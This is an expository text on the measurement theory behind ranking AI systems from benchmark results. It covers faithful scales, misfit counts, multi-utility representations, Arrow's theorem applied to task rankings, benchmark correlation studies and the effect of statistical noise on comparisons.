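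The proof uses only the speeds 1 and 2, so a second attribute with just two values, such as pass and fail, is enough to cause the problem. Whether the problem arises then depends on the first attribute. If evaluators record accuracy in whole percentage points and rescale speed to lie strictly between 0 and 1, then accuracy plus speed is a faithful φ, because a lead of one point outweighs any difference in speed. When accuracies can be arbitrarily close together, no fixed weight on speed is small enough to guarantee this.

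A set D of systems is *order-dense* if, whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ⪰ d ⪰ y. A weak order on a set S of any size has a faithful φ if and only if S has a countable order-dense subset. Later authors usually credit this result to Birkhoff (1948) and Debreu (1954).

To construct φ from such a subset, we list its members as d₁, d₂, d₃, … For each n, we add 2⁻ⁿ to φ(x) if x ⪰ dₙ, and add it a second time if x ≻ dₙ. If x ⪰ y, then φ(x) includes every term that φ(y) includes, so φ(x) ≥ φ(y). If x ≻ y, some dₖ satisfies x ⪰ dₖ ⪰ y. When x ≻ dₖ, φ(x) includes the second 2⁻ᵏ and φ(y) does not, because dₖ ⪰ y. When x ∼ dₖ, we have dₖ ≻ y, so φ(x) includes the first 2⁻ᵏ and φ(y) does not. In both cases φ(x) is larger than φ(y) by at least 2⁻ᵏ.

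Conversely, given a faithful φ, we can build a countable order-dense set. For every pair of rational numbers with some value of φ between them, we choose one system whose value lies between them. Then, wherever x ≻ y and no system lies strictly between them, we add one of the systems level with x. This adds only countably many systems, because each such gap between values of φ contains a rational number that lies in no other gap. Suppes and Zinnes note that this direction relies on the axiom of choice, the principle that allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once.

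The lexicographic order fails the condition. A system between (a, 2) and (a, 1) must have accuracy a, so an order-dense set must contain at least one system with accuracy a for every real number a, and therefore cannot be countable.

This obstacle never arises for systems with finite descriptions, because there are only countably many of them. The weighted sum therefore gives a faithful φ for any weak order on these systems, including a lexicographic one. This holds even if a system's true success rate can be any real number between 0 and 1, because the proof depends on how many systems there are, not on how many scores are possible. If an evaluator can't find faithful numbers for real AI systems, the cause is always an incomparable pair or a failure of transitivity.

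### One-way and two-way conditions

Faithfulness means that x ⪰ y if and only if φ(x) ≥ φ(y). Some authors state only that x ⪰ y implies φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and "homomorphism" can refer to either version. A function that assigns the number 7 to every system satisfies the one-way condition for every relation, since 7 ≥ 7, but it gives no information about any of the systems.

Rizza compares a measurement scale to a code meant to let a reader recover the observations from the numbers. The reader can recover the whole relation from faithful numbers. If the numbers meet only the one-way condition, the reader can infer only that x ⪰ y is false when φ(x) < φ(y).

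The mean score meets the one-way condition for relation (2), "at least as good in every category", because a system that does at least as well in every category has at least as high a mean. A's mean is 63.3 and B's is 60.0, so B is not at least as good as A in every category. However, A's higher mean does not imply that A is at least as good as B in every category, and in fact A scores 40 on long documents while B scores 80.

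A stronger requirement adds that x ≻ y implies φ(x) > φ(y), which rules out the constant function whenever some system is strictly above another. For a complete relation, the two requirements together are equivalent to faithfulness, because if x ⪰ y fails, completeness gives y ≻ x, and so φ(y) > φ(x). For an incomplete relation, they are weaker than faithfulness. For example, the mean meets both requirements for relation (2), but it ranks A, B and C, which that relation leaves incomparable.

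When a relation has a cycle, the one-way condition forces ties. Under relation (3), it requires φ(A) ≥ φ(B) ≥ φ(C) ≥ φ(A), so the three numbers must be equal. An evaluator who checked only this condition could publish 2, 2, 2 and 1 without discovering the cycle.

Both conditions allow systems to share a number, which is why Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe a homomorphism as many-to-one. When A and C both have a mean of 56.7, a faithful φ must give them the same number, even though C scores 20 points higher than A in mathematics.

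### Correcting a published condition

The distinction matters for Perrier's proposal, which is the closest thing to a published definition of φ for AI systems. Perrier would like φ_T to preserve the relation ⪰_T and writes the condition as

s₁ ⪰ s₂ ⟹ φ_T(s₁) ≤ φ_T(s₂).

This condition is one-way, and its inequality is reversed. Read literally, it requires the more capable system to have a lower or equal number. The mean scores violate it, since A ⪰ B but A's score of 63.3 is higher than B's 60.0, while finishing positions (1 for A, 2 for B and so on) satisfy it. The reversal is almost certainly a mistake, because Perrier elsewhere describes mapping "is at least as capable as" to the relation ≥ on the real numbers.

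In the same paper, the four-item declaration that Perrier wants for every measurement includes a second formula, which is two-way but also has its inequality reversed. It requires that a ⪯ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b), where a ⪯ b means that b is at least as capable as a.

The reversed inequality is the less serious of the two errors. Among their first examples of matching structures, Suppes and Zinnes pair the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, ordered by ≤, with 20, 4, 1 and −5, ordered the other way. An author can choose either direction as long as readers know which one it is, and multiplying every number by −1 converts one into the other. The missing half of the condition is harder to put right. If we only turn the inequality round, the constant function still passes. The corrected condition is

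s₁ ⪰_T s₂ ⟺ φ_T(s₁) ≥ φ_T(s₂).

It also restores the subscript T on the relation.

### Measuring the misfit

The *misfit* of φ measures how far its numbers are from being faithful, which is useful when no faithful φ exists or when an institute has already published its numbers. It is the share of ordered pairs (x, y) of different systems for which one of x ⪰ y and φ(x) ≥ φ(y) holds but the other does not. The misfit is 0 exactly when φ is faithful.

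Four systems form 12 ordered pairs, two for each pair of systems. How many disagreements a pair of systems contributes depends on the relation between the two systems and on the numbers assigned to them.

| Relation between x and y | φ(x) > φ(y) | φ(x) = φ(y) | φ(x) < φ(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x ∼ y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomparable | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the bottom row, giving incomparable systems the same number is worse than ranking them. Equal numbers imply that each system is at least as capable as the other, which is false in both directions, while different numbers imply a false statement in only one direction.

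Here are the disagreements, out of 12, for three choices of φ on the invented data.

| φ | (1) Higher mean | (2) At least as good in every category | (3) Ahead in more categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| A, B and C equal, D lower | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Same number for all | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The mean has a misfit of 3 in 12, or 25%, against relation (2). All three disagreements are orderings without support, because the mean ranks A above B, A above C and B above C, while the relation leaves these pairs incomparable. No other φ has a lower misfit, since every φ disagrees with the relation at least once on each incomparable pair.

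The mean's misfit against relation (3) is 2 in 12, or about 17%. Both disagreements come from the pair A and C, because the mean puts A above C although C leads in two of the three categories. No φ has fewer disagreements. A total of 0 would require a faithful φ, which the cycle rules out. A total of 1 would require one tie among A, B and C with the other two results correct. This is impossible because, for example, φ(A) = φ(B), φ(B) > φ(C) and φ(C) > φ(A) can't all be true. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B, each with D last, also have two disagreements.

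The second row of the table meets the one-way condition for relation (3) and the mean does not, but the mean has the lower misfit. The one-way condition rules out ranking x below y when x ⪰ y holds, but it allows orderings that the relation does not support. The misfit counts both kinds of error equally. An evaluator who considers one kind worse should report the two counts separately.

If the relation has no ties or incomparable pairs and all the numbers differ, the misfit equals (1 − τ)/2, where Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order in opposite ways. Random rankings therefore have an average misfit of 50%, and a completely reversed ranking has a misfit of 100%.

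Easy comparisons can make a misfit look small. Suppose we add ten weak systems to S that have a clear order among themselves and that each lose to A, B, C and D in every category. There are now 14 systems and 182 ordered pairs. The mean still disagrees with relation (2) on the same three pairs, but the misfit has dropped from 25% to 1.6%. A reader choosing among A, B and C is no better off. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of disagreements and the pairs involved alongside the percentage.

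Untested comparisons should stay out of the calculation. Under relation (2), if the mathematics results are missing, the results on code and long documents still settle 8 of the 12 ordered pairs. Counting ordered pairs is useful here because these results settle some pairs of systems in only one direction. The evaluator can compute the misfit on the 8 settled pairs and report that the other 4 are open.

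### Repeating the check on new tasks and new systems

A misfit of 0 between the mean score and the relation "higher mean" is guaranteed, because the score was used to define the relation. The check becomes informative if the evaluator keeps φ fixed and establishes the relation again on tasks that were not used to choose φ. Suppose that new tasks in the same three categories give these results.

| System | Code | Mathematics | Long documents | New mean | Old mean |
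|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 57 | 39 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| B | 61 | 41 | 78 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| C | 42 | 77 | 49 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| D | 29 | 36 | 34 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

B is now above A. The old numbers disagree with the new relation on both ordered pairs of A and B, so the misfit is 2 in 12. Most of the change comes from A's score for code, which fell by 12 points, while no other score moved by more than 3. We would expect this pattern if A's developer had trained it on the original coding questions, but a batch of questions that was harder for A in particular could also produce it. Relations (2) and (3) hold for the same pairs as before, and their misfits are still 3 and 2.

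The comparison has to use the original φ, because recomputing φ from the new results would bring the misfit back to 0. If no new tasks are available, the evaluator can split T at random, compute φ from one half and the relation from the other, and repeat this for many splits. The splits show how much the order depends on which tasks are in the test. They can't reveal that a system had already seen the questions, because it would have seen both halves.

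Another test is to add a system, such as system E from the discussion of the EU AI Act, which scored 60, 50 and 80 in the three categories and ties with A on the mean. The counts become 5 for A and E, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. A's count has risen from 4 to 5 although A has not changed, while the means of the original four systems stay the same. Anyone who publishes counts therefore has to publish the list of systems with them and recompute the counts whenever the list changes.

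With five systems there are 20 ordered pairs. The table gives the disagreements between the mean score and each relation.

| Relation | Four systems | With E | Lowest possible with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Higher mean | 0 of 12 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| (2) At least as good in every category | 3 of 12 | 6 of 20 | 5 |
| (3) Ahead in more categories | 2 of 12 | 3 of 20 | 2 |

For relations (2) and (3), the mean is no longer among the best choices of φ. It gives A and E the same number, but relation (2) leaves them incomparable and relation (3) puts A above E. Giving A a slightly higher number than E would remove one disagreement in each row.

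Adding a new system gives a stronger test when evaluators compare systems directly, for example by asking judges. Suppose twenty systems already have a strict order. The evaluator compares the new system with one in the middle, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on, and finds its place in at most five comparisons. That place implies how the new system should compare with each of the other fifteen or more systems. The evaluator can then run those comparisons and count how many results match. If the relation is a weak order, all of them should match, apart from sampling error.

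### Faithful numbers for a bad comparison

The misfit measures how well the numbers reproduce a relation, but a low misfit is not evidence that the relation compares capability. A relation that ranks AI systems by the length of their names, or by the verdicts of a judge that always prefers the longer answer, can have a misfit of 0.

Moffat makes a similar point about search engines in the exchange with Ferrante and colleagues. Moffat argues that if a raw score is not a defensible measure of how useful the results are to the searcher, replacing it with evenly spaced values is unlikely to help. In Moffat's view, critics of a score should offer arguments or data about what users find useful. The same applies to φ, because changing the numbers while keeping the order also keeps any mistakes in the order.

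How much an evaluator has to check beyond faithfulness depends partly on their view of what capability is. Perrier contrasts realists, who hold that capability is an objective property of the system, with operationalists, who hold that it is only the result of a stated procedure, such as a benchmark. If the evaluator carries out the benchmark correctly, the relation it defines can still be wrong about capability on the realist view, but not on the operationalist view. Perrier adopts realism as a working hypothesis and would accept consistent and predictive results as evidence that the property exists.

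The dispute makes less difference in practice than it might seem, because an operationalist who uses the ranking to choose a system for next year's work also relies on it to predict results outside the benchmark. The operationalist therefore has the same reason to test it on new tasks.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. For a buyer who doesn't know the mix of work, relation (2) is a sensible comparison but the mean doesn't represent it faithfully, so the evaluator should publish more information than the mean. If A scored high because questions leaked, the mean does represent "higher mean on T" faithfully, but the evaluator has to replace the tasks.

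## When each system is better at something

Relation (2), "at least as good in every category", puts A, B and C above D but leaves the three incomparable with one another, so no single φ is faithful to it. An average with a positive weight on each category still ranks A, B and C, but their order depends on the weights.

Suitable weights can produce all six orders of the three systems.

| Weights in % (code, mathematics, long documents) | A | B | C | D | Order |
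|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 33.3 | A, B, C, D |
| 50, 40, 10 | 73 | 54 | 57 | 32.5 | A, C, B, D |
| 40, 10, 50 | 62 | 68 | 49 | 33 | B, A, C, D |
| 10, 20, 70 | 49 | 70 | 55 | 34.5 | B, C, A, D |
| 20, 70, 10 | 64 | 48 | 69 | 34 | C, A, B, D |
| 10, 50, 40 | 55 | 58 | 64 | 34.5 | C, B, A, D |

D is always last because none of its scores exceeds 35 and no other system scores below 40. A reader who sees only one row can't tell which results hold for all weights. For example, with weights of 10, 20 and 70, C leads D by 20.5 points and B leads A by 21. C would keep its lead under any weights, but B loses its lead when the weights are equal.

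### A set of functions instead of one

Several functions together can represent the relation exactly. A *multi-utility representation* of ⪰ is a set U of functions from S to the real numbers such that

x ⪰ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The idea comes from economics, where "utility" is a number that represents preferences. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, questioned whether people can compare every pair of options. He dropped that assumption and obtained a single function that gives preferred options higher numbers, although an option with a higher number is not always preferred. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the Multi-Utility Representation of Preference Relations*, studied sets of functions that together recover the whole relation.

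For relation (2), the three category scores are such a set by definition. Every preorder has one. For each system z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ⪰ z and 0 otherwise. Suppose x ⪰ y. Whenever u_z(y) = 1, we have y ⪰ z, so x ⪰ z by transitivity and u_z(x) = 1. Hence u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Conversely, suppose u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Since y ⪰ y, we have u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1, which means x ⪰ y.

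Only preorders have such a representation, because a relation that requires all the functions to agree is always reflexive and transitive. Relation (3), "ahead in more categories", has a cycle, so it is not transitive and no set of functions represents it.

### How few functions are enough

The construction above uses one function per system, which is usually more than necessary. In *Partially Ordered Sets*, Dushnik and Miller (1941) defined the *dimension* of an order without ties as the smallest number of complete rankings such that x is above y in the order exactly when x is above y in every ranking. On a finite set, the dimension is also the smallest number of functions in a multi-utility representation.

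The dimension of the invented example is 2. One function isn't enough, since some pairs are incomparable. From lowest to highest, the code score gives the order D, C, B, A, and the average with weights of 10, 50 and 40 gives D, A, B, C. These two functions are enough because any two of A, B and C appear in opposite orders, while D is lowest in both.

| System | Code score | Average with weights 10, 50, 40 |
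|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 58 |
| C | 40 | 64 |
| D | 30 | 34.5 |

An evaluator could publish these two columns, and readers could recover relation (2) for all pairs. They could not recover it from any two of the original categories, because A beats B in both code and mathematics, B beats C in both code and long documents, and C beats A in both mathematics and long documents.

The dimension is the number of functions needed to record the comparisons, and it may be smaller than the number of skills. The two columns don't show that B's strength is long documents. They may also fail when another system is added to S. Suppose system F scores 85 in code, 30 in mathematics and 30 in long documents. F is incomparable with D, but it is above D in both columns because its weighted average is 35.5. Changing the weights to 5, 50 and 45 fixes this.

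Some orders need more functions. Suppose three specialists each score 80 in one category and 20 in the other two, and three generalists each score 20 in one category and 80 in the other two. The code specialist is incomparable with the generalist that is weak at code, so some function u must put the specialist higher. The same goes for the mathematics specialist and the generalist that is weak at mathematics. A single u can't do both. It would have to satisfy

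u(code specialist) > u(weak at code) ≥ u(mathematics specialist) > u(weak at mathematics) ≥ u(code specialist),

so the code specialist's number would be larger than itself. Each category therefore needs its own function. The same pattern with 18 categories and 36 systems needs 18 functions.

### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

An evaluator who wants a single order could instead try to merge the rankings from the separate categories. Perrier warns that the theoretical basis for combining AI's many attributes, or even ordering them, can be tenuous. A theorem about voting, from Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), makes one difficulty precise. Arrow considered rules that turn several voters' rankings of candidates into one weak order. If the categories are the voters and the systems are the candidates, the conditions in the now standard version are:

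- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a weak order for every combination of rankings. An evaluator needs this when choosing the rule before seeing the results.
- *Unanimity*: if x is above y in every category, x is above y in the merged order.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the merged order of x and y depends only on how x and y compare in each category, so the position of a third system makes no difference.
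- *No dictator*: there is no category whose strict results always carry over to the merged order, whatever happens in the others.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more systems and a finite number of categories, no rule meets all four conditions.

A special case is easy to prove. Suppose there are three categories, and the rule treats all categories alike and all systems alike. Independence then implies that every 2–1 split is decided the same way, either for the majority, for the minority or as a tie. In the invented data, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 2 to 1. The merged order would contain this cycle if the majority prevailed, and the reverse cycle if the minority did. An order can't contain a cycle, so every 2–1 split must produce a tie. Now suppose that two categories rank three systems x, y, z and the other ranks them z, x, y. The categories split 2 to 1 between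 x and z, and also between y and z, so x and y both tie with z and therefore with each other. But x is above y in every category, so unanimity requires x to be strictly higher, which is a contradiction. The full theorem also covers rules that treat categories unequally, and shows that any such rule meeting the conditions must make one category a dictator.

### How a weak newcomer changes the leader

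Rank points are a common way to merge rankings. In each category, a system gets one point for every system it beats.

| System | Code | Mathematics | Long documents | Total | Total after F joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | – | – | – | – | 3 |

A, B and C tie with 6 points each. When F joins, A beats it in all three categories and gains 3 points, while B and C lose to it in code and gain only 2 each. A now leads, although the category scores of A, B and C have not changed. No one who can use A has a reason to choose F, yet F's results break the tie between A and B, which violates independence.

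A developer could exploit this. If B's developer released a system with scores of 25, 30 and 75 instead, B would have 9 points and A and C would have 8 each. The release would help B because the new system would beat A and C on long documents, taking points from them, but would not beat B.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied Arrow's theorem to machine learning. They measured how differently a benchmark's tasks rank models, and how much the overall ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that merge rankings, they found that the overall ranking was less stable when the tasks ranked models more differently. A benchmark designer who adds varied tasks to get a fuller picture should therefore expect a less stable ranking.

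### What each way out costs

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. The mean uses the sizes of each system's own scores, so F can't change the means of A and B. Using the mean requires an assumption about how many points in mathematics equal one point in code, and the table of weights shows how much the comparison depends on this assumption. Whether score sizes on different tasks can be compared at all is a separate question about scales.

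Another option is to give up the unrestricted domain. With an odd number of categories and no tied scores, relation (3) can't form a cycle if every group of three systems contains one that is never last of the three in any category. The invented data fail this condition because, among the top three systems, A is last in long documents, B in mathematics and C in code. An evaluator can't make the results meet the condition, though, and adding one system can break it. Dropping the tasks that cause the failure simplifies the order but discards evidence of real differences between the systems.

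The evaluator can also accept that some pairs are incomparable, but the share of pairs that can be ranked then falls quickly as categories are added. If the rankings in k categories were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems is ahead in all of them would be 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1 in 4 for three categories and 1 in 131,072 for eighteen. Real rankings are strongly correlated, so fewer pairs are incomparable in practice.

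Partial knowledge about the mix of work can make some of these pairs comparable. Suppose a buyer knows only that code will make up at least 30% of the work. A leads C by 50 points in code, and C's larger lead over A is 20 points, in mathematics. The worst mix for A is therefore 30% code and 70% mathematics, and even then A's advantage of 0.3 × 50 = 15 exceeds C's advantage of 0.7 × 20 = 14. So A is better than C for every mix the buyer considers possible, while B remains incomparable with both. The resulting order again has a multi-utility representation, with one function for each possible mix.

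Jansen and co-authors developed a more general version for comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2023) covers both criteria for which only the order is meaningful and criteria for which differences are meaningful too. One classifier dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits this information. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (2024) reports the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates, and gives a statistical test of whether a new classifier belongs to that set. In the invented example, the corresponding set under relation (2) is A, B and C.

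Later work by Liu extends the comparison from a fixed list of tasks to every possible task. Liu proves a theorem about two systems with the same budget and a finite number of possible inputs and actions. A decision rule gives the probability of each action on each input. The new system is at least as good as the old one on every task with bounded losses exactly when it can match or approximate every rule the old system can carry out by choosing at random among the rules it can carry out itself. If there is even one rule it can't match or approximate this way, it is strictly worse on some task. "Better at everything" is therefore an extremely demanding claim, partly because the theorem includes tasks that reward wrong answers, which few buyers care about. Relation (2) is useful only for a set of tasks chosen for a purpose.

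### How close real results are to one dimension

If AI systems ranked in the same order on nearly all tasks, these difficulties would rarely matter. Different leaders on two leaderboards are not enough to show that the order changes between tasks. On Scale Labs' site, Claude Opus 5.5 leads a test of paid remote work with 21.25, while GPT-6.1 Sol leads another test, MultiChallenge, with 81.95. To show that Opus 5.5 and Sol are incomparable, one would need both systems' results on both tests.

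Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, compared pairs of benchmarks using the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.73 would mean that about 77% of pairs of models would be in the same order on both benchmarks.

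Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to have higher correlations. The METR results in this data set run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. The correlation may be much lower among models released within a few months of each other. Some of the correlations are also based on only five models that both benchmarks tested.

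This agreement motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number based on its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale, much as item response theory does for people and questions. The index's correlations with the benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. They are high partly because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

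Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the data behind the index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. One component accounted for about half the variation. The weights Epoch lists for it are all positive, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it rises when a model improves on any of the listed benchmarks. One other component was borderline significant compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise.

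The smaller component has positive weights on tests in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42), and negative weights on video questions (−0.35) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). The five models with the highest values on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

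A component that accounts for half the variation doesn't rule out incomparable systems. In the invented data, the leading component accounts for 47% of the variation and also has only positive weights, yet A, B and C are incomparable. However, half the variation across dozens of benchmarks is a much stronger regularity than 47% across three categories. Epoch also filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

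Epoch considers two explanations for the common component. One underlying ability may drive performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it would improve performance on all of them. Alternatively, the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

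### Ability profiles

The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, doubts that this kind of analysis can count abilities. It points out that an ability shared by most models in the data, or missing from most of them, produces little variation and so doesn't show up as a component. The number of components therefore depends on which models and benchmarks are included. One earlier study of language models found three factors and another found one. The objection is sound, and it also applies to claims that there are several factors.

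Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the dimensions in advance in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). ADeLe has 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o, a language model, rated the demand of each of 16,108 test questions on each dimension, from level 0 to level 5 or above. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

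A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, estimated from questions that demand no more on any other dimension than on this one. The preprint of *General Scales* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, this percentage would fall below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

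The preprint compares 15 models, and their profiles cross in the middle of the range. Very large models did best on knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step, even some small ones, did better on logic, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. On the whole battery, Llama-3.1-405B scored 68.3%, and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.8%. Given the general pattern, we would expect the small model to be better at logic and the large one at knowledge, so relation (2) would leave them incomparable.

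The researchers also trained a program to predict each model's successes from the demand ratings. They measured how often it gave a success a higher probability than a failure, where guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, though it doesn't establish that there are exactly 18 abilities.

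The models in the preprint are now old, and the strongest is OpenAI's o1. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* extends the analysis to 21 models, still without any from the Claude family, and finds progress over time in all ten groups of dimensions it examines. It also notes a weakness in how ADeLe estimates uneven profiles. Suppose a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences fails a question that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. The failure lowers its estimate for formal sciences, although it probably failed because it knows too little natural science, and the method ignores the question when estimating natural sciences. Real profiles could therefore be more uneven than the published ones.

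### Profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied a similar method to six models from Google and OpenAI. They estimated eight abilities from 19,535 test questions and asked 410 employees which abilities matter for 18 kinds of work. The six profiles had much the same shape, with knowledge, language and social understanding high and reasoning about objects low. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18 kinds of work, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second.

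Even here, the two leading models are incomparable under relation (2) if we take the estimates at face value. On the study's logarithmic scale, Flash scores 5.06 to Pro's 4.90 for integrating and controlling information, while Pro scores 4.25 to Flash's 2.37 for planning. Flash's lead of 0.16 is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Under relation (2), such a small lead prevents a comparison just as a large one would, so the relation needs some allowance for error before anyone applies it to real profiles.

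The order is stable partly because the weights are similar across activities. Employees gave planning, memory and language high importance for nearly every activity, so the 18 activities amount to far fewer than 18 independent comparisons. Where the weights differed, the order sometimes changed. For example, GPT-4o mini was the best of the four weaker models at building rapport. Prunty and colleagues also varied how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and on average nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise orders stayed the same. Most changes were between models with similar profiles.

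These findings are consistent with both a dominant common factor and differences that matter for particular uses. Most abilities have risen together over several years of models, so a single number loses little information when comparing an old model with a new one. But buyers more often choose among recent systems with similar overall scores, and the common factor distinguishes these least. Someone who needs answers about chemistry would learn almost nothing from comparing the small reasoning model's 69.8% with Llama-3.1-405B's 68.3%, but could learn a good deal from their profiles.

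## When the comparisons are noisy

So far, we have treated the success rates in the invented data as exact. In practice, an evaluator estimates success rates from a limited number of tasks, so when two systems are close, the weaker one will sometimes score higher.

### How often the weaker system comes out ahead

Suppose one system can solve 60% of all tasks of some kind and another can solve 58%. An evaluator tests each on 500 tasks, drawn at random and separately for each system. A success rate p observed on n tasks has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of independent estimates add, so the gap between the two scores has a standard error of

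√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The true gap of 2 points is 0.64 standard errors. A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far below its mean about 26% of the time, so the weaker system scores higher in about that share of such tests (counting half of the exact ties).

Giving both systems the same tasks usually helps, because an unusually hard batch then lowers both scores. If b is the share of n tasks that only the better system solves, and c the share that only the weaker one solves, then the gap is b − c and its variance is (b + c − (b − c)²)/n. For a given gap, the error is smaller when the systems disagree on fewer tasks.

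| Tasks that exactly one system solves | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the weaker system scores higher | Tasks needed to cut this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.4% | 3.1 points | 26% | about 3,270 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 16% | about 1,350 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 8% | about 670 |

The top row applies when knowing whether one system succeeded on a task doesn't help predict whether the other did, in which case sharing tasks has no benefit. Readers can't tell which row applies from the two success rates alone, so an evaluator who uses shared tasks should also publish b and c.

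### Gaps too small to count

An evaluator might call one system better only if its score is more than 5 points higher. If A, B and C have mean scores of 63.3, 60.0 and 56.7, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A ≻ C because their scores differ by more than 5 points. Equality is no longer transitive, as in the earlier example with scores of 50, 52 and 54, so no faithful φ exists.

Theories of preference have the same difficulty. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, observed that they generally assume transitive indifference, although people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. He introduced *semiorders* to do without this assumption. A semiorder is a relation ≻ in which nothing is above itself and two conditions hold for all w, x, y and z:

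- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Scott and Suppes showed in 1958 that every semiorder on a finite set has a representation with a fixed threshold δ > 0:

x ≻ y if and only if φ(x) > φ(y) + δ.

The second condition is necessary. If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then φ(w) is more than 2δ above φ(y), so for any z, φ(z) must be more than δ below φ(w) or more than δ above φ(y).

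The mean scores with δ = 5 are a representation of this kind. Under the threshold rule, the verdicts also determine the order of tied systems. A beats C but B does not beat C, so φ(A) > φ(C) + δ ≥ φ(B), which puts A above B. This inference is reasonable for a judge who consistently overlooks small differences, but weak for noisy scores, because a verdict near the threshold could change with the next batch of tasks.

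### Confidence intervals and overlap

A single δ is unsuitable when the evaluator has tested some systems much more than others. In 1970 the mathematician Peter Fishburn studied *interval orders*, which allow for this. Each system x has an interval from l(x) to u(x), and x ≻ y if and only if l(x) > u(y). If all the intervals have the same width, the result is a semiorder.

When the intervals have unequal widths, the condition on chains can fail. Suppose three well-tested systems have the intervals 62–65, 58–61 and 54–57, and a new system with few results has the interval 50–68. The three are in a strict order, but the new system is not above or below any of them.

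A leaderboard that ranks one system above another only when their confidence intervals do not overlap uses an interval order, so ≻ never contains a cycle. However, two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If two independent scores each have standard error s, their 95% intervals extend 1.96s to either side, so they are disjoint only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. The standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so a test of the difference at the 5% level requires a gap of only about 2.77s.

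This matters for the invented data if the evaluator gave each system its own 200 tasks in each category.

| System | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63.3 | 59.8 to 66.8 |
| B | 60.0 | 56.3 to 63.7 |
| C | 56.7 | 52.9 to 60.4 |
| D | 33.3 | 29.6 to 37.1 |

The intervals of A and C overlap, but A leads C by 2.56 standard errors. Equally good systems would show a gap that large in only about 1% of tests. An evaluator who compares all six pairs needs a stricter limit, about 2.64 standard errors, to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. A's lead falls just short of that limit, but it could well exceed it if the evaluator gave both systems the same tasks.

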